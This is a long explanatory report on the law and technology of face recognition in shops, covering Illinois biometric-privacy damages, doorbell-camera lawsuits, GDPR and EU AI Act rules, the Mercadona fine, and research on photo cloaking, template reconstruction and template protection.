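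### Fifty visits to one shop

If a shop scanned a woman's face without her consent on each of 50 visits, the amount it might owe her depended for a long time on whether it had broken the law once or 50 times.

In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that every fingerprint scan without consent gives rise to a new claim. White Castle, a hamburger chain, required its employees to scan a finger to see their pay slips. It argued that a company can collect the same fingerprint only once, since after that it already has it. The court disagreed because the system had to capture the fingerprint again each time to compare it with the stored copy. A shop camera works in the same way, because it makes a new template on each visit.

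On that reading, the woman could ask for 50 × $1,000 = $50,000 if the shop was negligent, or $250,000 if it was reckless. With 10,000 customers like her, the shop would face claims of $500 million to $2.5 billion. White Castle warned that its own damages could reach $17 billion. Claims Journal (2023) reported that the majority replied that courts could award less than the full amount, and that the legislature should address any concern about excessive damages.

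The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to at most one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from them by the same method. This reduced the woman's maximum to $1,000 or $5,000, and the total for 10,000 customers to between $10 million and $50 million. A similar limit applies to disclosure, but separately for each recipient, so a shop that also sent her template to a software company might owe her for that as well.

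On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the new limit also applies to lawsuits already under way in August 2024, because it changes what people can recover and not what companies must do. One plaintiff had scanned his finger about 1,500 times to enter a railway's premises. In *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, who work for a law firm that defends companies, calculate that the most he could recover fell from $7.5 million to $5,000. They call the ruling a "watershed win".

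The Seventh Circuit's ruling may not settle the question. The case depended on state law, so the federal judges were predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would say. Several state courts had already decided the opposite, and the state's supreme court could still agree with them, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. The firm also notes that the Seventh Circuit treated $1,000 and $5,000 as maximums, so a judge may award less.

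Lawyers expect settlements to shrink, but a large class can still make a case expensive. *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge let a class action proceed for potentially more than 22,000 truck drivers. For 22,000 drivers, one recovery each of $1,000 to $5,000 would total $22 million to $110 million. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that Apple faces a claim of up to $32.5 billion over face scans in its Photos app, which equals 6.5 million recoveries of $5,000 each.

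Samsung won a similar case that month because its phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. A vendor whose software keeps every template on the shop's own cameras might try the same defence, but it would not help the shop.

### Ring, Nest and the person walking past

Two lawsuits about doorbell cameras show how hard it is to get consent from somebody who merely walks into view. Amazon's Ring cameras have an optional feature called Familiar Faces, which recognizes regular visitors to a home or business. The owner can label up to 50 faces, and the app then names those people in its alerts, such as "Sarah at Front Door", according to the Miami Herald. A small shop could presumably use the labels as a cheap watchlist for shoplifters.

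The owner chooses to turn the feature on, and Sarah may have agreed to it. But the software has to examine everyone who comes to the door to find out whether that person is Sarah. Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued in Seattle on 1 June 2026, alleging that Ring had made a template of his face without his consent, according to *Amazon Faces Class Action Over Ring Facial Recognition Feature* (Agraz, 2026). He wants to represent millions of others and asks for at least $5 million. That figure is a poor guide to what the case is worth, because federal courts hear most class actions only if more than $5 million is at stake.

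Amazon had said earlier that it encrypts face data, does not share it and deletes unidentified faces after 30 days, according to Ferra.ru's *На Amazon подали в суд за распознавание лиц в дверных звонках Ring* (2026). In September it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues, among other things, that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use general state laws to create biometric rights that legislators never granted (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

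The second argument is serious, because most states have no law like Illinois'. The first leaves passers-by in a difficult position, because a man who walks his dog past 30 doorbells cannot tell which have the feature switched on, and only the owners and Amazon could check.

Google's Nest cameras have a similar feature, Familiar Face Detection, which comes with a paid subscription. Three lawsuits over it became one case on 4 September (Levine, 2026, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*). The plaintiffs allege that a Nest camera makes and saves a face template of everyone who appears, including children, and that Google does not disclose how long it keeps unfamiliar faces. They had until 19 October to file a joint complaint. Google's answer does not appear to be public yet.

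Getting consent from passers-by may be difficult. A visitor could sign a release in an app beforehand, but the camera would still have to scan other people to determine that they had not signed. A doorbell could wait to scan until somebody presses the button and agrees on a screen, which would protect people on the pavement but make the feature much less convenient. A camera could also scan faces only when it detects a signal from the phone of someone who has agreed, but it might then scan a companion who has not.

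The companies seem to have found no better way to deal with Illinois law than to leave face recognition off. Ring restricts it in Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, according to Gadget Review's *Amazon Facing Class Action Lawsuit Over Ring Facial-Recognition Scans*, and the Nest plaintiffs allege that Google disables its version in Illinois. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that Google knows the practice is legally risky, but it may equally show that Google obeys such laws where they exist.

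### States where only the government can sue

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent, though neither has to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A Texan whom a shop has scanned can complain to him but can't make him act. He did act against Meta, and Ring's caution in Texas suggests that a law can change what companies do without letting individuals sue. But an attorney general with limited staff is more likely to pursue Meta than a small grocery chain.

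Washington state has had a biometric law since 2017, which the attorney general enforces. Its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs and video, and face templates are made from these. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) describes a building in downtown Spokane that scans everybody who walks in, and calls the technology "virtually unregulated" in the state.

Individuals can sue under some biometric laws outside Illinois, although Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) claims that no other such law in the country allows it. New York City's law does, within limits, as does Portland's ban on private face recognition in places open to the public. A 2023 Washington health privacy law counts biometric data as health data and allows private lawsuits, though it is unclear how much this helps shoppers. Elsewhere, people mostly depend on general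 consumer law, which the FTC used against Rite Aid.

### When a face becomes biometric data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, treats a picture of a recognisable shopper as personal data. The picture becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that can identify a particular person or confirm their identity, such as by making a face recognition template. Article 9 forbids using biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless one of its listed exceptions applies.

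The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave several shop examples in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Article 9 does not cover a screen that estimates a customer's age and sex to choose an advertisement, provided it makes no templates to single people out. It does cover a system that recognizes returning customers to keep showing them suitable advertisements, even if the system never obtains their names. The codes that Kohler's Chinese showrooms gave to visitors would therefore be covered.

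The Board also considered a hotel that recognises its VIP guests. Even if the VIPs have agreed, the hotel needs consent from everyone else the camera scans, and deleting the others' templates at once does not remove that requirement. A shop that wanted to greet loyalty scheme members at its front door would therefore face the same obstacle as in Australia.

A shop looking for thieves could try to rely on a few other exceptions. One covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but walking through a shop with an uncovered face hardly counts as making a face template public. Another covers data that a company needs for legal claims. A third allows processing for a substantial public interest, but only under an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects people's rights. A company's "legitimate interest", which is enough for ordinary security cameras, is not one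 of the exceptions.

In Britain, Facewatch relies on the third exception, for substantial public interest, because national law counts preventing unlawful acts as such an interest. Dutch law allows the use of biometrics where necessary for security, but the Dutch regulator interprets this narrowly. When it warned a supermarket in 2020 about using face recognition against shoplifters, it gave a nuclear power station as an example of a place that might qualify.

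### Mercadona's list of people banned by courts

Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, had a strong case for using face recognition. In 2020 it installed the technology in dozens of shops to find people whom criminal courts had banned from entering them. Rite Aid, by contrast, put people on its watchlist because an employee suspected them. Mercadona also said that its system took 0.3 seconds to check each face and discard it if it matched nobody on the list.

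The Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, found in July 2021 that Mercadona had broken the GDPR. Mercadona had relied partly on the regulation's exception for legal claims. The agency accepted that a court order gave the company a right to keep certain people out, but said this did not justify making face templates of every other customer, including children. No Spanish law authorised such scanning in the substantial public interest. A Barcelona court had reasoned similarly in February, when it refused to let Mercadona use its face recognition system against two convicted men because the measure protected the company's private interests.

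The agency set a fine of €3.15 million:

| Failing | Fine |
|---|---|
| No valid legal basis or exception | €2,000,000 |
| Processing more data than necessary | €500,000 |
| Not designing the system to protect data | €500,000 |
| Poor information for customers | €100,000 |
| Inadequate risk assessment | €50,000 |

The risk assessment had overlooked Mercadona's employees, whom the cameras also scanned. Mercadona got a 20% discount for paying early, which brought the fine to €2.52 million, or about 0.01% of its 2020 sales. It had already ended the trial that spring.

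Bunnings had a looser watchlist and scanned its customers in much the same way, yet Australia's tribunal excused it from getting consent. The outcomes differ mostly because of how the two laws are worded. An Australian retailer can rely on a reasonable belief that scanning is necessary, whereas a Spanish retailer needs a law establishing that necessity, which Spain's legislature has not passed.

### A red or green light at the tobacconist's

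A camera that falls outside Article 9 can still be unlawful. Some French tobacconists installed cameras that estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy tobacco and show a green or red light. The cameras do not store or send the pictures. France's regulator, the CNIL, concluded in 2025 that they were unnecessary and disproportionate, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

The reasoning is mostly practical. The camera only estimates age, so the shopkeeper still has to check proof of age, and the scan adds little. It also examines everyone in view, including a pensioner buying a newspaper. The GDPR gives people a right to object to such processing, but customers cannot exercise it once the camera has scanned them.

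Lewis Silkin describes the cameras as processing biometric data. That is doubtful under the GDPR's definition, because estimating that a man is about 40 does not identify him. The CNIL did not need to show that the data was biometric, because the requirements of necessity and proportionality apply to all personal data.

The makers could reply that the camera saves work even if it cannot replace an identity check. A shop could set it to pass only people who look well over 25 and ask the rest for a document. That would catch most of the errors, but an experienced shopkeeper can already see that a 60-year-old is old enough. The argument is stronger for an unattended self-service till, where the alternative is to ask every customer for a document.

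A similar test applies to advertising screens. An owner can advertise shampoo without knowing a shopper's age, so they would have to explain why simply counting passers-by is not enough.

### What the AI Act bans

Four of the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern faces, and all have applied since February 2025. They do not ban face recognition altogether, although the Act is often described that way.

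The EU AI Act's most important prohibition for face databases covers AI systems that "create or expand" such databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV footage. This closely describes the method of Clearview and PimEyes. The ban applies only to scraping, and only when it is untargeted. Facebook did not scrape the pictures that its users uploaded, and Madison Square Garden's collection of portraits from particular law firms' websites was arguably targeted. The European Commission's guidelines add that the ban does not cover collecting faces to train an image generator that identifies nobody. The GDPR may still forbid all of these practices.

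The Act's reference to CCTV footage may affect retailers. A shop that turned its recordings of every visitor into a searchable gallery, as Kmart did in Australia, might count as scraping CCTV footage. The Act does not define scraping, and no court seems to have decided whether it covers this practice.

The Act's ban also applies only to companies that offer a system in the EU or whose results are used there. An American company that scraped Europeans' pictures and sold searches only to American customers could fall outside it. The GDPR reaches further because it contains the monitoring rule that Clearview is disputing in Britain, and several European regulators have fined the company under the GDPR.

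The EU AI Act's best-known prohibition, on live face identification in public places, applies only to law enforcement, meaning the police and those acting on their behalf. It does not cover a supermarket trying to prevent theft from its own shelves, and the Act leaves such private uses to Article 9 of the GDPR. The prohibition could, however, apply to a shop that ran a live watchlist at the request of the police.

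The emotion-recognition ban applies to workplaces and schools. A shop may not use a camera to infer whether its cashiers are cheerful, but the ban does not stop it from doing this to customers. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover a supermarket system that looks for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as the system does not track employees. The science behind reading intentions from faces is weak, so this looks to me like the least defensible gap in the Act.

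The fourth prohibition covers systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. It does not list age or sex, so it does not cover screens that estimate them.

### What the Act asks of shops, and when

Live face identification by private companies is "high-risk" under the Act, as is emotion recognition. Developers will have to test such systems for accuracy, document how they work, and design them so that people can supervise them. Before a shop acts on an identification, two competent people must separately confirm it, the same safeguard that Foodstuffs used in New Zealand. The shop must also keep logs and tell people that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. A system that meets these duties can still be illegal under the GDPR.

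Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Vendors have a reason to sell early, because systems already on sale before that date can avoid most of the rules unless their makers change the design significantly.

The amendments left the prohibitions in place and did not postpone the duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to biometric sorting by age or sex. That duty has applied since August 2026, so an advertising screen in a European shopping centre that uses either technique needs a notice, even if it deletes the face data immediately.

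### Who pays, and what changed

In Illinois, private lawyers do most of the enforcing, and the people scanned get the money left after legal fees. In Europe, regulators decide which cases to take, and fines go to the state. Europeans can also sue for compensation under the GDPR, but they have to show they suffered some damage, and the law sets no fixed sum per person.

The Spanish agency's fine against Mercadona was worth about $3 million, which would cover damages for negligently scanning 3,000 shoppers in Illinois. Facebook's settlement in Illinois was more than 200 times as large. Mercadona's fine was also far below the GDPR's maximum of 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for a prohibited practice.

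Small fines can still work if the company also has to stop using face recognition. Mercadona gave up its system, and Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois. But these are individual cases. Nobody publishes a count of shops using face recognition in either place, so it is impossible to say how many comply. The Illinois system also misses some violations, because customers who do not know about a camera cannot sue over it.

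### The argument over security

Retail and restaurant groups have fought the Illinois law for years, mainly over its cost. In 2023 the Restaurant Law Center, joined by the National Retail Federation, complained in its *Motion for Leave to File a Brief as Amici Curiae* of "abusive lawsuits" over technical violations that had harmed nobody. The groups argued that staff benefit from secure timekeeping systems and provide their fingerprints knowingly. The 2024 amendment dealt with the most persuasive part of this complaint. The remaining requirements are not very demanding, because an employer knows its employees and can ask each one to sign a form.

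Shops with watchlists have a better argument against requiring consent. They cannot ask a violent offender for permission, and they cannot use the system at all if they have to ask every customer, so a consent rule for cameras at the door is in practice a ban. Without the rule, the customers it protects would lose a few milliseconds of privacy, while an employee whom a known offender attacks may end up in hospital.

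Defenders of consent reply that the law is meant to give people control of their own biometric data, and that this right would be weak if companies could override it whenever they had a good reason. They can also point out that the benefit was modest in the best trial so far, at Foodstuffs.

I find the retailers' point about consent convincing, but it does not mean that each shop should decide for itself when to scan. A legislature could permit watchlists only for violent repeat offenders, and require independent accuracy tests and a quick way to challenge an entry. The GDPR already allows EU countries to pass such a law, but Illinois would have to amend its Act.

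## Technical protections: hiding faces, protecting templates and deleting data

Laws against scanning and scraping only help where somebody can enforce them, so researchers have looked for technical ways to limit the harm. People can alter their photographs before posting them, companies can disguise the templates they store, and camera systems can keep less data or avoid recognising faces at all.

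### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that "cloak" a photograph by slightly changing its pixels, so that face recognition software misreads it but friends still recognise the person. If a company has copied only cloaked photographs of someone, an ordinary picture of them from a shop camera should not match any of those photographs.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, start with the woman's photograph *x* and a photograph *t* of somebody whose template is very different. They then look for a change δ to the pixels that solves

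$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(t)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

where *f* is a network that makes templates and ρ limits how visible the change can be. The altered picture still looks like the woman, but its template is close to the other person's. Shan and colleagues reported that cloaks protected people at least 95% of the time, and 100% of the time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half the photographs had no cloak, a decoy identity kept protection above 80%.

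*LowKey* pushes a face's template away from the original without aiming at a particular stranger's. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) calculate the change against four networks at once, hoping that a cloak that misleads all four will also mislead a fifth. They include face detection and alignment in the calculation because a real system performs those steps before it makes a template.

To test both tools, they cloaked every gallery picture of 100 celebrities and searched with ordinary pictures. The table gives the share of searches in which the closest match was the right person:

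| Gallery photographs | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse in this test than in its developers' own. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the earlier test used a gallery of only 50 pictures. Fawkes's developers also assumed that a company would train its network on each person's photographs, whereas most systems use an already trained network and compare templates.

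### The disadvantage of publishing first

Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph the woman posted, she can't change that copy. The company can try new networks on it for as long as her face stays recognisable, and the cloak has to mislead all of them.

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested two ways for a company to exploit this. One is to wait for a newer recognition model. The April 2021 update of Fawkes failed against MagFace, a network published a month earlier. LowKey misled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had trained further on faces.

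The other way to defeat cloaking is to train the network on cloaked pictures, which anyone can make with the cloaking tools. The researchers cloaked pictures of half the celebrities in their collection and trained a network to give cloaked and ordinary pictures of the same person similar templates. Before this training, the network failed on 55–77% of pictures of people who had used a cloak, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, the cloak users were no better protected than anyone else.

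Switching to a better cloak later doesn't help much either. The updated Fawkes cloak misled one network every time, but only 6% of the time when half of a person's pictures still had the original cloak. Even one uncloaked picture can undo much of the protection, and most people already have uncloaked pictures online.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that a company could keep its best network and use one that resists cloaking only when the first was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs. The company would then have little reason to reject the resistant network, even if it were slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs. They also built a detector that identified cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could discard those and look for others.

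Their experiments used tidy celebrity photographs with one cloak user at a time, which may have made the company's job easier, but the argument about who moves first doesn't depend on that. They also worry that cloaks can leave people worse off, because someone who would have kept their pictures offline may post them, believing the pictures are safe.

### Cloaks of 2025 and 2026

Newer cloaks are easier to use. The method in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) needs one photograph of a person, from which it generates eight artificial pictures of them. It uses these to compute a single cloak that the person can add to any later photograph. The cloak protected 81–88% of pictures on average across six recognition networks. *Protego* (2025) describes a cloak that bends to fit the pose and expression in each picture.

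Companies may also be able to remove a cloak from a photograph. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, found that image restoration software partly undid an earlier cloak called Chameleon. They trained their own cloak against a network that tries to restore the original image, and it held up better against the methods they tested. They don't guarantee that it will resist other methods, and someone could train a better restorer once the photographs are public.

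Two re-tests suggest that published success rates are often too high. *AuraMask* (2026) reports that the network ArcFace still matched 97% of LowKey pictures and 92% of Fawkes pictures to their originals. Matching an altered picture to its original is easier than matching pictures taken on different days, but the result is still poor for tools meant to move a picture's template away from the original. Another network, FaceNet, matched only 47% of the LowKey pictures, so the protection depends heavily on which software the searcher uses.

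Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, identified a likely reason for many of the inflated figures. They surveyed 13 cloaking methods and found that researchers had usually tested them on whole photographs or roughly cropped ones. A real system first aligns the face, which resamples the pixels and can destroy the cloak's finely tuned pattern. On three modern networks, alignment cut a standard cloak's success rate from 40.9% to 1.9%. On Face++, the cloak protected 13% of pictures, compared with 72% in the usual laboratory test.

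When Parlayıcı and colleagues designed the cloak to account for alignment, as LowKey's developers had done in 2021, its success on the modern networks rose from 1.9% to 47%. A stronger type of cloak reached 84%. So cloaks can work on current software that their designers never saw. But these experiments did not test future networks or networks trained to resist the new cloaks, and people must still choose a cloak before they post a picture, without knowing which network will later be used on it. The 2021 conclusion therefore still holds. A cloak may delay identification by a stranger with old software, but it is not reliable protection against a company that keeps its pictures and updates its networks.

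Outsiders can test a cloak against free networks and paid services, but not against a private network such as Clearview's, and a user won't normally find out if it has failed. People can instead ask a face search site to remove their pictures. This avoids the need to fool a network, but it relies on the site to find them all.

Shoppers can also wear glasses or face paint that mislead a camera, like the patterns in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026). Because the shop has already chosen its software, they can adapt their disguise to it if they know what it is, but they rarely do. If the shop keeps its footage, it can also search it again years later with a better network, when the shopper can no longer change the disguise.

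### Rebuilding a face from its template

Data protection law encourages companies to keep no more data than they need, which is one reason many store templates instead of photographs. Several experiments contradict the assumption that templates are anonymous, but *DiffMI* (2025) notes that many systems treat them that way and often leave them unencrypted.

The usual attack needs a stolen template and access to the software that made it. The attacker runs many public photographs through the software to get a template for each, then trains a second network to turn templates back into pictures. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trained its network on 70,000 photographs. The network draws the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately, adds the skin, and combines them into a whole face.

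At a matching threshold that only 0.1% of strangers would pass, the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph in 99.9% of cases and a different photograph of the same person in 95.1%. The second rate matters more, because a thief with no photograph of the victim could use the rebuilt face to search for one. That rate fell to about 33% on a harder collection with large differences in age. With templates from another network, ElasticFace, it was 74% even on the easier collection.

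In a survey by Shen and colleagues, 85% of participants thought these rebuilt faces looked more like the originals than those produced by rival methods. The survey only compared methods, so it doesn't show how many people would recognise a friend from a rebuilt face.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used a ready-made image generator to rebuild faces from templates in less than three seconds each. When they used less than 30% of a template's numbers, about a third of the rebuilt faces still passed as the right person. Splitting a template between two servers is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, because a hacker who breaks into one still gets half of the template.

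These experiments show that deleting the pictures but keeping the templates, as happened with five million templates in the Canadian malls, does not make a database anonymous. An attack is much harder for someone who cannot use the right software. That may protect some systems, including Bunnings's, but customers have to rely on the company's assurance.

### Disguising and encrypting templates

A cancellable template is a face template that a company can replace after a theft, even though the person can't replace their face. The software makes an ordinary template, scrambles it with a secret key and stores only the scrambled version. When the person returns, the software scrambles the new template with the same key and compares the two scrambled versions. If the database leaks, the company chooses a new key and makes new templates that don't match the stolen ones.

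If a face template were just four numbers, (0.5, −0.1, 0.7, 0.5), a key might reverse their order and then flip the sign of the first. The stored version would be (−0.5, 0.7, −0.1, 0.5). Two templates scrambled with the same key are exactly as far apart as before, so matching still works. But anyone who steals the key can undo the scrambling. Real methods therefore also discard information, for example by keeping only whether each number is positive or negative, which can make matching less accurate.

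Han and colleagues attacked three such methods. PolyProtect combines a template's numbers in equations that differ for each person, MLP-Hash rotates the template and reduces each number to a 0 or 1, and SlerpFace rotates it towards random noise. The table shows how often four recognition networks accepted a rebuilt face as the right person, in per cent:

| Stored template | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
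|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 98.3 | 90.7 | 66.5 | 76.9 |
| MLP-Hash | 82.1 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 71.6 |
| PolyProtect | 50.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
| SlerpFace | 79.4 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 15.4 |

MLP-Hash did badly, partly because the researchers gave everyone the same key, although its designers intended each person to have their own. PolyProtect and SlerpFace did much better, except against MobileFace.

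Giving each person a separate key works well on a phone, which only has to check whether a face is its owner's. A shop's software has to compare each visitor with everyone on the watchlist, so it would have to scramble the visitor's face with every key, or 1,000 times for a list of 1,000 people. Using a single key for everyone is faster but riskier.

Encryption is the other approach. Ordinary encryption protects templates on a stolen disk, but the software has to decrypt them to compare them, so a hacker inside the running system may be able to read them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The server calculates an encrypted similarity score, which only the key holder can read. Comparing one visitor with 10,000 templates of 512 numbers each takes about five million multiplications, and each is far slower on encrypted numbers unless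 the software can process many together. Han and colleagues warn that this approach requires a lot of computation and reduces accuracy, but they don't measure its speed.

Researchers can attack a published protection method, as Han and colleagues did, but customers still have to trust the shop to use the method, store the keys separately from the templates and delete the original photographs. A watchlist usually has to include those photographs so that a guard can compare faces, and a thief who steals them doesn't need to reconstruct faces from the templates. Template protection is therefore more useful for a gallery of returning customers than for a watchlist.

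### Keeping less in the first place

If the camera makes and compares the templates, a break-in at a central server exposes fewer people. A researcher who buys the same model can watch its network traffic to see how much it sends. But a template of 512 numbers takes up only about two kilobytes, so templates for 10,000 visitors would take up about 20 megabytes, as much as a few minutes of video. An encrypted transfer of that size is easy to miss. The manufacturer can also use a software update to change what the camera sends.

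Immediate deletion of non-matches, which Bunnings did within milliseconds, is harder to check because an outsider cannot see whether the data is gone. An auditor with access to the system could have a volunteer walk past the camera, then search the storage, logs and backups for the volunteer's face. Without such an audit, people have to trust the operator, which can itself be mistaken about what its supplier keeps.

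Blurring protects stored video only if it removes enough detail. In one of the LowKey experiments, smoothing the pictures slightly did not reduce the chance that the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches. Covering the face with a solid block is safer. Blurring a recording also does not delete any template that the software made beforehand. An outsider can test the blurring by running recognition software on a sample of the published or stored video, but cannot tell from the sample whether an unblurred copy exists.

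A shop can also look for theft without identifying anyone. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes Paza, a system that tracks people's bodies and hands. If someone stays in view for at least three seconds and, for example, moves a hand towards their body or seems to pick something up, Paza sends five pictures of them to a general AI model, which judges whether they have hidden an item.

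Yagersew tested this last step on 169 staged clips. The model caught 51 of 86 thefts (59.3%) and wrongly flagged 6 of 83 innocent clips. Yagersew attributes most of the misses to thefts that happened between the five pictures. Yagersew expects better results in a real shop but has not yet tested that.

False alerts could be a bigger problem. Suppose a shop has 1,200 visits a day and sends 10% of visitors to the model, which is within the range Yagersew expects. If the model wrongly flags 7% of those 120 people, the shop gets about eight false alerts a day. If there are two thefts a day, the model would catch about one. The false alerts would not come from mistaking a customer for a known thief, but a guard could still accuse someone who was putting away a phone.

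Paza overwrites its video buffer every five seconds and by default deletes alert pictures after 24 hours. Its code is public, so outsiders can inspect these rules, but a shop can change the settings. Yagersew also says that Paza makes faces unrecognisable, but reports no test of this. The effects described, such as outlines and greyscale, apply to the monitoring screen, while the AI model receives cropped pictures of the person. A shop can run everything on its own computers, but if it uses an outside AI service, it sends those cropped pictures to that service.

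### Which harm each measure addresses

| Measure | Harm it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cloaking photographs | Identification by strangers, for a time | Newer or adapted networks, and pictures without a cloak |
| Cancellable or encrypted templates | Leaks | Misuse by whoever holds the keys |
| Processing on the camera | Leaks from a central server | False alerts, and a change of purpose by the shop |
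| Deleting non-matches | Leaks, and later use of shoppers' faces for marketing | New names on the watchlist |
| Blurring recordings | Leaks, and later searches of old footage | Recognition before the blurring |
| Detecting actions only | False alerts from mistaken identity, and recognition for other purposes | Misread gestures |

Except for action detection, these measures do little to reduce false alerts, which depend more on the threshold, the watchlist pictures and the guard. Action detection also does the most to prevent a change of purpose, because there is no gallery a company could add its opponents to. But it can't recognise a violent customer before he does anything, which is what Bunnings wanted. A shop that later wants this may be able to add face recognition to the same cameras with new software.
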